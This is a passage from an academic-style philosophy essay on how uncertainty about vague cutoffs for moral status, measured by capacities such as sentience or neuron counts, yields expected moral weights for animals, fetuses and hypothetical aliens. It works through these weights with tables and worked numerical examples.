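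Their example is the head of a foundation with $10 million to give away. A malaria charity would turn the money into 100,000 extra years of healthy human life. Cage-free campaigns would improve conditions for 380 million hens for about a year each. She is 99 per cent sure that this has no value, but gives 1 per cent credence to a view on which each hen's improvement is worth a hundredth of a healthy human year. On that view the campaigns are worth 3.8 million years. Their expected value is 1 per cent of that, or 38,000 years, so she should fund the malaria charity.

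Williams doubts that moral uncertainty should affect choices in the way that factual uncertainty does. MacAskill and colleagues argue that the two deserve the same treatment. They describe Sophie, who is certain that she ought not to eat persons but unsure whether chickens are persons. She doesn't know whether her doubt is about what chickens experience or about what makes something a person. If the two kinds of doubt called for different decisions, she might have to spend a lot of effort working out which kind she has before deciding whether to eat chicken. MacAskill and colleagues find this bizarre. Their argument is a good one for someone who thinks there is a hidden cutoff, but not for someone who thinks that no cutoff is correct.

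### The cumulative share as a moral weight

Suppose that moral status is all or nothing, and that the same benefit to a being with status is worth the same amount wherever the cutoff lies (the equal stakes assumption). If an adult human has a weight of 1 and the cutoff is t, a being with capacity c has a weight of 1 when c is at least t, and 0 otherwise. Its expected weight is therefore the probability that the cutoff lies at or below c, which is the cumulative share at c, usually written F(c).

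Suppose someone has a credence of 0.5 in a cutoff at 0.2, 0.3 in a cutoff at 0.5, and 0.2 in a cutoff at 0.8. Beings 100, 300, 600 and 900 then have expected weights of 0, 0.5, 0.8 and 1, respectively. With a uniform distribution from 0 to 1, F(c) is c.

F(c) measures only how likely a being is to count, so a decision-maker still has to multiply it by the size of the benefit. If being 400 would escape a pain half as bad as the human's, the uniform distribution gives that benefit a weight of 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. A less sentient being may also feel pain less intensely, which makes it easy to discount twice. Discounting twice is legitimate for someone who believes both that status requires enough sentience and that weaker pains matter less. But someone who takes the 0.4 to reflect how weakly the being feels shouldn't then reduce the size of its pain for the same reason.

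Conversely, any weight function w that starts at 0, never falls as capacity rises, and reaches 1 at the adult human level defines a probability distribution over cutoffs. The probability that the cutoff lies between a and b is w(b) − w(a). None of these probabilities is negative, because w never falls, and they sum to one because w rises from 0 to 1. The total probability of cutoffs up to c is w(c), the original weight. If the weight is c², for instance, the cutoff has a probability of 0.16 − 0.09 = 0.07 of lying between 0.3 and 0.4, and 0.81 − 0.64 = 0.17 of lying between 0.8 and 0.9. Where the weight jumps, the distribution gives a single cutoff positive probability.

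St. Jules uses the same construction for people who weight animals by how many neurons they have. Each number of neurons is a separate standard, and meeting one more standard adds the difference between two successive values of the weight function. If moral weight is proportional to neurons and a human with 80 billion neurons has a weight of 1, each neuron adds one 80-billionth, and an animal with 100 million neurons has a weight of 1/800.

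Averaging over cutoffs rules out very little. It excludes any weight function that decreases at some point, since that would require negative probabilities. But someone who gives a chicken a weight of 0.01 and someone who gives it 0.9 can each find a distribution that produces their weight, so their disagreement becomes one about the distribution's shape.

### When the capacity is uncertain too

Nobody knows exactly how sentient a crab is, so a decision-maker can find the cumulative share for each degree of sentience the crab might have, then average these shares, weighting each by the probability of that degree. This gives the probability that the crab's sentience reaches the cutoff. If the cutoffs are uniformly distributed from 0 to 1, this probability equals the crab's expected degree of sentience, so she needs only a best estimate of how sentient it is.

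With some distributions of cutoffs, a best estimate of an animal's sentience can be misleading. Suppose the cutoffs are uniform between 0.4 and 0.6, and a crab's sentience is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.5. Its average sentience is 0.4, and no cutoffs fall below that, so a charity using only the best estimate would ignore crabs. But there's an even chance that the crab's sentience is 0.5, and half the cutoffs fall below that, so its expected weight is 0.25.

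This calculation assumes that beliefs about the capacity and beliefs about the cutoff are independent, which may be false if both depend on the same theory of consciousness. Suppose someone is split evenly between a theory on which the crab's capacity is 0.6 and the cutoff is 0.5, and another on which the crab's capacity is 0.2 and the cutoff is 0.1. The crab has status on both theories, so its expected weight is 1. If she assumed independence, she would give a probability of one quarter to a capacity of 0.2 with a cutoff of 0.5, where the crab lacks status, and get an expected weight of 0.75.

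Only some of this uncertainty is worth paying to reduce. MacAskill and colleagues calculate what perfect moral information would be worth to the head of the foundation. She has a 1 per cent chance of learning that the hens matter and switching her grant, for a gain of 3.7 million years. That makes the information worth 37,000 years, or $3.7 million at the malaria charity's prices. The calculation assumes that she can find out whether the hens matter, which she can't if their status is unsettled only because the cutoff is vague.

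### The same average with a different risk

If moral status rises in proportion to the capacity, a being at 0.3 has a weight of 0.3. A uniform distribution over cutoffs gives it the same expected weight. A thousand such beings are therefore worth 300 adult humans on both approaches.

With graded status, however, they are certain to be worth 300. With a cutoff, they have a 30 per cent chance of being worth 1,000 and a 70 per cent chance of being worth nothing, because the same cutoff applies to all of them. Someone who cares only about the average will treat these prospects alike, but a risk-averse person may not.

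Suppose the alternative is to give the same benefit to 250 adult humans, who have status on every cutoff. In Lara Buchak's theory of rational choice, a cautious person may weight the chance of doing better than the worst outcome by less than its probability, for example by squaring the probability. Helping the thousand beings is then worth 0.3² × 1,000 = 90, so a cautious person who believes in a cutoff helps the humans. If she believes in graded status, she compares a certain 300 with a certain 250 and helps the beings. MacAskill and colleagues assume neutrality towards risk for simplicity, but they are open to Buchak's theory. They insist only that people should have the same attitude to moral risk as to empirical risk.

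Helping more beings doesn't reduce this risk, though it would if the uncertainty about each being were independent. Suppose the cutoff were known to be 0.5 and each of the thousand beings had an independent 30 per cent chance of being above it. The number with status would then have about a 95 per cent chance of lying between 271 and 329, which is almost as safe as graded status. With a shared cutoff, beings at 0.3 either all have status or all lack it, so helping a million of them is as risky as helping one. A donor can't fully hedge by supporting a second species either, because any cutoff that gives status to a being at 0.3 also gives it to a being at 0.7.

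Whether caution makes sense here depends on what the probabilities represent. An epistemicist thinks there is a hidden fact about whether the thousand beings have moral status, so helping them may benefit nobody who matters. For a degree theorist, it is 0.3 true that they have status, and no hidden fact could make the help worthless, so it's unclear what a cautious person would be guarding against.

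The average also differs from the weight that any single cutoff gives, because on each cutoff a being counts fully or not at all. A philosopher who believes that all beings with moral status have it equally can use a weight of 0.3 to make decisions without believing that any being has partial moral status.

### A pregnancy week by week

A distribution can also describe the zygote developing in Dougherty's incubator, by giving the probability that moral status has begun by each week. The probabilities in the table are invented. The first 5 per cent is for views on which status begins once there is a distinct human organism. The last 10 per cent is for views on which it begins only after birth, which is later than the table covers.

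MacAskill and colleagues imagine a woman, Isobel, deciding between an abortion and giving the child up for adoption. Suppose that ending the life of a being with moral status is a wrong of 100 units if it is wrong at all, and that continuing the pregnancy would make her 15 units worse off. The third column applies if ending the pregnancy is always wrong once moral status has begun. The fourth applies if there is a 50 per cent chance that it is permissible even then, perhaps because, as Judith Jarvis Thomson argued, a person's right to life doesn't include a right to use someone else's body.

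| Week | Probability that status has begun | Expected wrong | Expected wrong if there is a 50% chance that abortion is permissible anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.05 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 12 | 0.08 | 8 | 4 |
| 20 | 0.20 | 20 | 10 |
| 24 | 0.40 | 40 | 20 |
| 30 | 0.70 | 70 | 35 |
| 40 | 0.90 | 90 | 45 |

On the first assumption, abortion has the higher expected choiceworthiness at week 12, but continuing the pregnancy does at week 20. On the second, this change happens between weeks 20 and 24. The weight rises gradually, but the better option still has to change at some point. This switch is less troubling than a sharp cutoff for status because the two options are almost equally good near it, so a small error matters little. If the probability were spread evenly over 40 weeks, a millisecond of development would add about one 24-billionth of the full weight.

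Ted Lockhart's *Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences* (2000) starts from a principle that ignores these differences: do whatever you are most confident is morally permissible, as Weatherson puts it in his review, *Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences, by Ted Lockhart*. Continuing a pregnancy is almost certainly permissible, so under this principle a woman with any doubt about abortion should continue. In the table, this gives the same answer at week 2 as at week 30, regardless of her 15 units. Lockhart amends the principle so that, if rightness comes in degrees, people should maximise expected rightness, but he still concludes that not having an abortion is the reasonable choice in the vast majority of cases.

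In *Abortion and Moral Safety*, Greenwell rejects the claim by some Catholic theologians that, for someone who doesn't know whether a fetus is a person, the only morally safe course is to act as if it is. He also argues that this course is unlikely to be the correct one.

In *Abortion and Moral Risk*, Moller (2011) criticises Lockhart for assuming that only moral norms matter. A woman could agree that the moral reasons favour continuing the pregnancy but reply that they are weak and that her other reasons for an abortion are much stronger. Moller thinks she should consider how likely the act is to be wrong, how wrong it would be, and how great a burden avoiding it would place on her, which are the three quantities behind the table. He thinks she should also consider any moral risk in the alternative and her responsibility for facing the choice, since people who brought a choice on themselves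 may have to accept greater burdens. He concludes that most women have a moral reason, "probably not a weak one", to avoid abortion, but that other considerations can override it. He warns against simply extending the argument to the law, because legislators would be imposing the burdens on others, which would itself be a serious wrong if abortion is permissible.

Moller thinks nearly all the moral risk usually lies on the side of abortion, but MacAskill and colleagues disagree. On some views of population ethics, it is wrong to create a person whose life won't be good enough, and on a demanding view of charity, the resources spent on a pregnancy should go towards preventing deaths elsewhere. A 10 per cent chance that continuing the pregnancy is a wrong of 50 units would raise its expected wrongness from 15 to 20 units. On the first assumption, continuing and aborting at week 20 would then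 be equally wrong in expectation.

Moller's discussion also shows a limit of any distribution over capacities. He focuses on the argument that killing is wrong because it deprives the victim of a valuable future. This argument doesn't depend on what the fetus can already feel or do. Someone who finds it slightly plausible has to give some probability to killing the fetus being wrong from very early on, however late she thinks sentience begins. The starting point still isn't entirely clear, because an embryo younger than about two weeks can split into twins and may not count as an individual organism.

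### When the stakes differ between standards

So far every cutoff has had equal stakes. But someone might think that if suffering requires self-awareness, it matters far more than it would if a simple aversion were enough. St. Jules's more general model allows for this by representing a being's welfare as a vector, a list of numbers with one entry for each exact standard. A standard specifies which functions a being must have, how sophisticated they must be, and how to measure the resulting welfare. One might require a model of the being's own attention and measure the strength of its felt desires. Another might require the ability to judge one's life as a whole and use a satisfaction score from 1 to 10. A being that doesn't meet a standard gets 0 for that entry, so most animals would have more zeros than humans.

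A weighted sum is one way to turn the vector into a single number. The weight on each entry is the probability that its standard applies, multiplied by how much welfare on that standard matters if it does. The probabilities can add up to more than one, because a person may value several kinds of welfare at once. Cutoffs with equal stakes are a special case in which every entry is 1 or 0 and every standard has the same importance.

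Suppose there are two standards, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. Humans meet both, and chickens meet only the first, where they have the same capacity for welfare as humans. Chickens therefore meet 80 per cent of the standards by credence. If welfare matters to degree a on the first standard and b on the second, a chicken's expected weight is 0.8a and a human's is 0.8a + 0.2b. The ratio between them depends on b/a:

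| Importance of the second standard relative to the first (b/a) | Chicken's expected weight as a share of a human's |
|---|---|
| 1/10,000 | 99.998% |
| 1 | 80% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 100 | 3.8% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0004% |

The 80 per cent therefore barely constrains the answer. The cumulative-share result still holds, but for a different distribution. If cutoff t has probability p(t) and stakes s(t), a being's weight relative to a human's is the sum of p(t) × s(t) over the cutoffs it reaches, divided by the same sum over all cutoffs. Raising the stakes on a cutoff has the same effect as raising its probability. If we know only that someone gives chickens a weight of 0.5, we can't tell whether she thinks they probably lack status or thinks the standards they fail are the important ones.

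The lowest figures in the table require certainty that chickens fail the second standard. If there is a 1 per cent chance that they meet it, their expected weight can't fall below 1 per cent of a human's, however large b becomes. If chickens were 80 per cent likely to meet each standard, rather than certain to meet one and certain to fail the other, their weight would be 80 per cent of a human's whatever the stakes. St. Jules doesn't find that plausible, because chickens almost definitely meet some standards and almost definitely fail others.

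Humans might also fail some standards. St. Jules imagines aliens with a more sophisticated kind of suffering, who find it unclear whether humans have it at all, and he suggests a probability of at least 1 per cent that such standards matter. He also gives a reason to doubt that humans fail any standard, which is that people define suffering by reference to their own case, so adding neurons to a human brain wouldn't make it truer that its owner can suffer. If the probability were 1 per cent and welfare on such a standard mattered 1,000 times as much as on all the others, a human would have an expected weight of 0.99 and an alien who met every standard would have 0.99 + 10 = 10.99, about eleven times as much.

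### Comparing value across moral views

It is hard to see what could justify any particular value of b/a. As MacAskill and colleagues explain, a moral view that ranks every option, including gambles, fixes how large one difference in value is compared with another within that view. But multiplying all of its values by ten leaves the ranking unchanged, so the size of the unit is arbitrary. It is therefore not obvious what it would mean for one unit on a utilitarian view to be larger or smaller than one unit on a rights-based view.

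They reply that some comparisons are nevertheless clear. If two forms of utilitarianism agree about human welfare and differ only on whether animals count, it's natural to suppose that saving a human life is equally valuable on both. The same goes for views that differ only in where they put the cutoff for sentience, since they all include adult humans, and this is the best reason for assuming equal stakes.

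This weighting assumes that the stakes are equal for each being. Lockhart proposed treating competing views as having the same amount at stake in each situation. Suppose someone can help either one human or a thousand beings at 0.3, and her credence is spread uniformly over cutoffs. With equal stakes for each being, she compares 1 with 300 and helps the thousand. On Lockhart's principle, she helps the human, because 70 per cent of her credence favours the human and only 30 per cent favours the beings. Sepielli (2006), in *Review of Ted Lockhart, Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences*, objects that the principle requires people to treat views equally even when more is at stake on one of them. The principle also has odd effects on the value of humans. MacAskill and colleagues consider a world of 100 humans and 800 animals. It is worth 100 if only humans count, and 500 if each animal counts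 for half a human. If these totals had to represent equal stakes, a human life would be worth only a fifth as much on the view that includes animals.

Even with humans as the common reference, there can be more than one natural comparison. MacAskill and colleagues suppose that, according to ordinary morality, a unit of human welfare is worth 10,000 and a unit of animal welfare is worth 1. Someone who also has some credence in the equality of all animals might mean that a unit of animal welfare is worth 10,000 too, or that a unit of human welfare is worth only 1. If she splits her credence evenly between ordinary morality and equality, an animal has about half the expected weight of a human on the first interpretation and about a five-thousandth on the second.

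The two envelopes problem has the same structure. One of two sealed envelopes contains twice as much money as the other. A person holding one of them calls its contents £x and reasons that the other is equally likely to contain £2x or £x/2. That averages £1.25x, so she concludes that she should swap. But by the same reasoning, she should then swap back. Her mistake is to treat x as a fixed amount when it stands for the smaller sum in one case and the larger in the other. If the envelopes contain £10 and £20, she is equally likely to gain or lose £10 by swapping.

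Measuring in pounds solves the original puzzle because a pound is worth the same whichever envelope she holds. In the moral version, animals get a weight of about a half if human welfare is the fixed unit, but about a five-thousandth if animal welfare is. A common unit for the moral version would likewise need to have the same value on both views.

Whether equality between humans and animals means raising the value of animals or lowering the value of humans can decide what someone should eat. MacAskill and colleagues assign values to the choices of Harry, who enjoys chicken but isn't sure that animals matter. On ordinary morality, eating chicken is better than the vegetarian meal by 89 units. If equality means raising the value of animals, eating chicken is worse by 9,910 units, so a credence of about 0.9 per cent in equality is enough to make the vegetarian meal the better choice. If equality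 means lowering the value of humans, eating chicken is worse by only 0.991 units, so he would need a credence of about 98.9 per cent.

MacAskill and colleagues think both comparisons are legitimate and that people can divide their credence between them. The version with higher stakes will then usually dominate the average, although they worry about allowing this when its probability is tiny. St. Jules doubts that dividing credence solves the problem, because averaging over possible units requires a further unit in which to compare them. He has suggested measuring everything against human suffering, which people know from their own experience. But there are several human standards, including pleasure, felt desire and judgments about one's life, and no common scale for them, so he prefers methods that don't compare value across views, such as a moral parliament.

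Cutoffs on a single scale of sentience avoid much of this difficulty, but it is still a substantive assumption that the stakes are the same wherever the cutoff falls. Someone who comes to believe that very little sentience is enough for moral status may conclude that shrimp matter as much as she thought humans did. She could also conclude that moral status matters less than she had thought, and value humans less instead.

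## Choosing the scale, range and shape of the distribution

If the stakes are the same at every cutoff, a being's moral weight is the share of the cutoffs at or below its capacity. That share depends on how the cutoffs are distributed. Anyone who uses the uniform distribution in St. Jules's comment, which sounds neutral, still has to decide what the numbers on the scale measure, where the interval begins and ends, and why every point in it should count equally.

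### Even spreads on different scales

The usual argument for a uniform distribution is the principle of indifference, which tells people to give possibilities equal probability when they have no reason to favour any. This works well for a die, but it can give conflicting answers for quantities that vary continuously, as the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand showed in 1889. His puzzle is to find the probability that a random chord of a circle (a straight line between two points on its edge) is longer than the sides of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. Someone who picks both ends of the chord at random gets one third. Someone who picks a random point along a radius as the chord's midpoint gets one half, and someone who picks the midpoint at random from the whole disc gets one quarter. The answers differ because each person spreads probability evenly over a different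 description of the possible chords.

Neuron counts show how much this matters for moral status. They may be a poor measure of sentience, but researchers can estimate them. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her collaborators do this by dissolving brain tissue into a suspension of cell nuclei and counting the nuclei in a sample. They estimated about 86 billion neurons for a human in 2009 and about 220 million for a chicken in 2016. The nematode *C. elegans* has 302.

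If the cutoff is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 86 billion neurons, a chicken's weight is 220 million divided by 86 billion, or about 0.0026. If the probability is instead spread evenly over the logarithm of the neuron count, starting at the nematode's 302 neurons, every tenfold increase gets the same probability. The chicken's weight is then log(220 million / 302) divided by log(86 billion / 302), or about 0.69.

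| Cutoffs spread evenly over | Chicken's weight | Chickens equal to one human |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons, from 0 | 0.0026 | 391 |
| Square root of neurons, from 0 | 0.051 | 20 |
| Logarithm of neurons, from 302 | 0.69 | 1.4 |
| Logarithm of neurons, from 1 million | 0.47 | 2.1 |

Both scales have results that are hard to accept. On the ordinary scale, nine tenths of the cutoffs lie between 8.6 billion and 86 billion neurons, so nearly all the probability goes to cutoffs that only large-brained animals could meet. On the logarithmic scale, half the cutoffs lie below about 5 million neurons, and the range from 302 to 3,020 gets as much probability as the range from 8.6 billion to 86 billion. If the logarithmic spread started at a single neuron, the nematode would have a moral weight of 0.23, and five nematodes would outweigh a human.

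One reply is that indifference should apply to whatever matters morally, and neurons are only a proxy for it. Someone who thinks sentience matters should then spread probability evenly over cutoffs measured in sentience. But sentience has no agreed unit. In the row of 1,001 beings, each step adds a thousandth of the adult human level only by stipulation. "Twice as sentient" could mean having experiences that are twice as intense or having twice as many kinds of experience, and an even spread over one would generally be uneven over the other.

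A logarithmic scale has the advantage of removing the effect of some disagreements about how sentience grows with neuron count. Suppose one researcher thinks sentience is proportional to the neuron count and another thinks it is proportional to the square root of the count. If each spreads the cutoffs evenly over sentience, they give the chicken 0.0026 and 0.051 respectively. If each spreads them evenly over the logarithm of sentience, starting from the nematode's level, both give it 0.69, because taking a square root halves every logarithm and leaves the ratio between them unchanged. However, this only works for disagreements about the exponent, and a logarithmic spread can't start at zero.

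St. Jules doubts that neuron counts should set the standard. He hesitates to attribute suffering to chickens or insects because they may lack some function that suffering requires, or may have it only in a form so simple that it hardly qualifies, not because they need more neurons doing what their neurons already do. The human count also includes about 69 billion neurons in the cerebellum, which is best known for coordinating movement. But St. Jules isn't sure enough to dismiss neuron-count standards, and if he gives them any credence, an animal's expected weight will rise at least slightly with its neuron count.

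### Where the range begins and ends

A uniform distribution that starts at 0 gives some weight to every being that has the capacity at all. A being with a thousandth of the adult human level has a weight of 0.001, so a billion such beings count as much as a million humans. Someone who finds this implausible could start the range at 0.1 and give no weight to any being below that. She would then have to explain why the range starts there, but a small mistake in the starting point would matter less than a small mistake in a single cutoff, because weight rises gradually above the starting point. A being at 0.101, for example, would have a weight of about 0.001.

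On a logarithmic scale, though, the choice of lower end matters even for beings far above it. Raising it from 302 neurons to 1 million, roughly the number in a honeybee, cuts the chicken's weight from 0.69 to 0.47, even though the chicken has 220 times as many neurons as the new minimum. The change removes the 42 per cent of cutoffs that lay below 1 million. The chicken and the human both met all of these, but they made up a larger share of the cutoffs the chicken met. On the ordinary scale, the same change lowers the chicken's weight only from 0.00256 to 0.00255.

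If the range ends at 1, the level of a typical adult, a uniform distribution gives humans below that level less moral weight. A person at 0.7 would have a weight of only 0.7. On the ordinary neuron scale, a person with 10 per cent fewer neurons than average would have a weight of 0.9. These unequal weights conflict with part of the reason most people accept a threshold for moral status, which is that they want everyone above it to be equal.

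A hospital that used the weights to allocate ventilators would put this person behind a typical adult, even if, as a defender of the method could reply, a weight of 0.7 doesn't mean partial moral status. Adding a view on which all humans count equally for some other reason, such as their relationships with one another, doesn't help enough, because any credence in a cutoff above a person's capacity still brings her weight below 1. If someone has a credence of 0.9 in the added view, for example, the person's weight is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.97.

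Full equality therefore requires the distribution's upper end to be no higher than the capacity of the least capable human. If that human is at 0.3 and the cutoffs are uniform from 0 to 0.3, every human has a weight of 1 and being 150 has a weight of 0.5. Every animal at 0.3 or above also has a weight of 1, which might include many mammals. This result is more generous to animals than most defenders of human equality intended, but they can't avoid it by citing capacities alone.

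The new upper end also needs a defence, and the best one relies on clear cases. Any acceptable way of making a vague term exact must classify the clear cases correctly, so someone who regards every human as a clear case of moral status has no reason to include a cutoff that some humans fail. This explains why the range can't extend above 0.3, but not why it should extend that far. If it stopped at 0.2, being 150 would have a weight of 0.75 instead of 0.5.

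The defence also works better for some capacities than for others. Newborn babies have almost no autonomy, so a range of autonomy cutoffs that ended below every human would be very narrow. Even on a scale of sentience, a permanently unconscious human would be at 0, so anyone who thinks that such humans matter for their own sake needs another ground for moral status.

### Standards that humans might fail

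The range could also extend above the typical adult human, but this need not change animals' weight relative to humans. If the cutoffs are uniform from 0 to 2, a being at 0.4 meets 20 per cent of them and an adult human at 1 meets 50 per cent, so the being still has 0.4 times the human's weight. Only beings that meet cutoffs above the human level gain relative to humans, and a being at 2 would count twice as much as a human.

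St. Jules doubts such standards because people define suffering by reference to the human case. He compares suffering to water. Once people have settled that water is H₂O, it makes no sense to ask whether something could be more like water than H₂O is. People are still working out which features of human suffering are essential to it, but he expects that no revision of the concept will exclude humans.

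This argument is stronger for the word "suffering" than for moral importance. Other beings might have kinds of welfare that humans lack, and the lack of a human word for them doesn't show that they matter less. Birch's thinking birds could also define suffering by reference to birds and conclude that no important standard lies above their own. Still, the argument gives some support to human equality, because infants and adults with cognitive disabilities are among the humans whose suffering people had in mind when they learned the word.

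St. Jules adds that his imagined aliens may doubt that humans share their kind of suffering only because they can't access human experience. Aliens or humans who could feel both kinds could compare them directly, as a person compares a headache with a disappointment, and wouldn't need a separate standard for each. Everyone might then agree that humans fail no important standard. He finds this reasonably likely but isn't confident of it, and thinks his minimum of 1 per cent for standards above humans could be too low.

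If he is right about the direct comparison, the aliens could still have greater moral weight than humans, because they might suffer more intensely or their brains might contain several systems that suffer at once. These differences should be counted in the size of the benefit or harm, not in the distribution over cutoffs. Counting them in both would overstate the aliens' weight, just as discounting twice understates a crab's.

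### Uniform, peaked and stepped distributions

Even with the scale and range fixed, the distribution of cutoffs can have many shapes. The table compares a uniform distribution from 0 to 1 with two alternatives. In the peaked distribution, the density rises linearly between 0 and 0.5 and falls linearly between 0.5 and 1. The stepped distribution has only three possible cutoffs: 0.1 (probability 0.5), 0.45 (probability 0.3) and 0.75 (probability 0.2).

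| Capacity | Weight if uniform | Weight if peaked | Weight if stepped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.82 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.98 | 1 |

The uniform distribution is simple, but it fits the idea of a vague threshold poorly because it treats even a clear case, such as being 20, as a 2 per cent case. The peaked distribution fits better because most of the change happens in the middle.

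The stepped distribution brings back a smaller sudden jump. The weight rises from 0.5 for a being at 0.449 to 0.8 for a being at 0.451. This could be reasonable if something important happens at 0.45, such as beings becoming able to anticipate their own future. A theorist who believes this doesn't need to treat all cutoffs as equally good candidates, but she has to show that the ability appears suddenly. If it also comes in degrees, she will need to spread the 0.3 increase over a range around 0.45.

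A bell curve suits someone who thinks that the borderline region itself has vague edges. Its slope never changes abruptly, so no point marks where the borderline cases begin. Its weakness is in its tails, the thin parts far from the centre. The logistic distribution looks almost the same as the normal distribution, the most familiar bell curve, but has fatter tails. If both have a centre of 0.5 and a standard deviation (a measure of the typical distance from the centre) of 0.1, a being at 0.4 has a weight of 0.16 on the normal curve and 0.14 on the logistic curve, and nobody could claim to know which is right. But a being at 0.1 has a weight of about 0.00003 on the normal curve and 0.0007 on the logistic curve. A billion such beings are worth about 32,000 humans on the normal curve and about 706,000 on the logistic curve. Judgments about borderline cases can't determine which figure is right,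 and the difference matters most for small animals that exist in huge numbers.

### Several capacities at once

Many theories involve more than one capacity, so a theorist has to decide how the cutoffs combine. Suppose a being is at 0.5 for both sentience and autonomy, and the two cutoffs are independent and uniform from 0 to 1. If moral status requires both capacities, the being has a weight of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If either capacity is enough, the being lacks moral status only when it misses both cutoffs, which has a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so its weight is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75.

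The cutoffs might not be independent, because a person who is lenient about sentience may be lenient about autonomy too. If the cutoffs are perfectly correlated and always equal, the being either passes both or fails both, so its weight is 0.5 whether moral status requires both capacities or just one. Another option is to average the two capacities into a single score with one cutoff. The table shows how these choices affect three beings.

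| Rule | Sentience 0.5, autonomy 0.5 | Sentience 0.9, autonomy 0.3 | Sentience 1, autonomy 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both needed, independent cutoffs | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0 |
| Both needed, same cutoff | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Average score | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Either suffices, same cutoff | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Either suffices, independent cutoffs | 0.75 | 0.93 | 1 |

The being that feels as much as a human but has no autonomy can have any weight from 0 to 1, depending on the rule. Moral philosophers have long disagreed about which rule is right, and a distribution over cutoffs doesn't settle it. Correlation between the cutoffs also affects the ranking, though this is easier to overlook. If both capacities are necessary, the balanced being in the first column ranks slightly below the being in the second when the cutoffs are independent, but well above it when the cutoffs are the same.

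Independence also makes the result depend on how finely someone divides the capacities. A being at 0.9 on one necessary capacity has a weight of 0.9. If a theorist splits that capacity into ten, each with its own independent cutoff, and the being is at 0.9 on all of them, its weight falls to 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. If any one of the ten is enough, a being at 0.1 on each has a weight of about 0.65. The theorist can sensibly reply that the parts of one capacity should have strongly correlated cutoffs, since someone who demands a lot of pain before a being counts will probably demand a lot of pleasure as well. With perfect correlation, splitting a capacity into equal parts changes nothing. But the theorist then has to estimate the correlations, which are no easier to justify than the cutoffs.

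### Borel's statistics of the heap

A theorist who doesn't want to stipulate the shape of the distribution might base it on how people use vague words. The French mathematician Émile Borel proposed something like this in a 1907 essay on the heap of wheat. *Borel on the Heap* (Égré and Barberousse 2014) describes it as probably the first statistical account of vagueness. Borel modelled people's judgments about heaps on errors of measurement, and thought it was a mistake to look for a number of grains at which a heap begins. When careful observers measure the same length, they agree on most of the decimals but not on the last, so 30 per cent might read a 5, 50 per cent a 6 and 20 per cent a 7. Such errors typically follow a bell curve. If judgments about heaps vary in the same way, the share of people who call a pile a heap rises smoothly with the number of grains.

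Borel also applied the idea to prices. Suppose the underlying price of a product falls by half a cent a week, but shops change their prices only in steps of five cents. As Égré and Barberousse work out the example, each week brings a one in ten chance of a five-cent cut, so the expected fall over 52 weeks is 26 cents, the sum of the small reductions. It would be a mistake to conclude that the shop price will never change because half a cent is too little to affect it. The sorites about moral status involves the same mistake if the cutoff is uncertain. A thousandth of extra sentience almost never takes a being across the cutoff, but when it does, the effect is a thousand times larger than the average effect.

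A researcher could apply Borel's method to moral status by asking many people whether each being in the row has moral status. The share who say yes would be the cumulative share for that being. Suppose the cutoffs people apply follow a bell curve with a centre of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2. About 31 per cent of people would then accept that being 400 has moral status, so its weight would be 0.31.

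But if people's answers were measurements of a hidden cutoff, the researcher should average them. With 1,000 independent answers, the average would have a standard error of only about 0.006, so she could be almost certain that the cutoff is close to 0.5 and that being 400 lacks moral status. Borel avoids such a precise cutoff because he denies that there is any absolute boundary to measure, so he can treat the variation between people as the result. An epistemicist can't do that, and she would also have to worry that people's errors aren't independent. All the respondents are human and most of them eat animals, so they may share a bias, which averaging wouldn't remove.

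Turning votes into degrees of truth also faces more general objections. The logician Petr Hájek, whom Égré and Barberousse quote, imagines that 70 per cent of people answer "yes" when asked whether the Sagrada Família is beautiful. He doubts that this makes "The Sagrada Família is beautiful" true to degree 0.7, because people had to treat "beautiful" as a yes-or-no matter. Williamson similarly sees "no prospect of reducing the truth conditions of vague sentences" to statistics about who agrees with them. Votes about moral status also face the problem that Floris and Timmer raised about conventions. In a society that practised slavery, the survey could have given enslaved people a low weight.

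### How a listener infers a threshold

The linguist Daniel Lassiter and the cognitive scientist Noah Goodman give a more detailed account of how the distribution over thresholds gets its shape. In their model, as Xiang, Kennedy and colleagues (2022) explain in *Pragmatic reasoning and semantic convention*, a listener hears a sentence such as "That pole is long" and has to infer both the pole's length and the threshold for "long". She starts with beliefs about how long poles usually are and a uniform distribution over thresholds. She then considers how likely a speaker would be to say the sentence for each combination of length and threshold, given that the speaker prefers sentences that are informative and take little effort.

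A small example with invented numbers shows the calculation. A shop sells poles of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 metres, which make up 10, 20, 40, 20 and 10 per cent of its stock. The speaker, describing one of the poles, can call it long or stay silent, and she never calls it long if it is shorter than the threshold. Suppose she has an even chance of speaking when calling the pole long would rule out half of the stock, and she responds strongly to differences in informativeness (a setting of 4 in the model). For each threshold, the listener multiplies the share of poles that reach it by the chance that the speaker would call such a pole long, then rescales the results so that they sum to one.

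| Threshold | Share of poles that reach it | Chance the speaker says "long" of such a pole | Listener's probability for the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 100% | 6% | 0.09 |
| 2 m | 90% | 9% | 0.12 |
| 3 m | 70% | 21% | 0.22 |
| 4 m | 30% | 89% | 0.41 |
| 5 m | 10% | 99.8% | 0.15 |

A threshold of 1 metre is unlikely because the sentence would then be true of every pole and hardly worth saying, and a threshold of 5 metres is unlikely because few poles reach it. The listener therefore starts with a uniform distribution and ends up with a peaked one, on which a 3-metre pole has a 0.44 probability of counting as long. The method for moral status needs this sort of distribution, and nobody had to stipulate its peak. But the uniform starting point is still a choice, and it faces Bertrand's problem because a distribution that is uniform in metres isn't uniform in the logarithm of metres.

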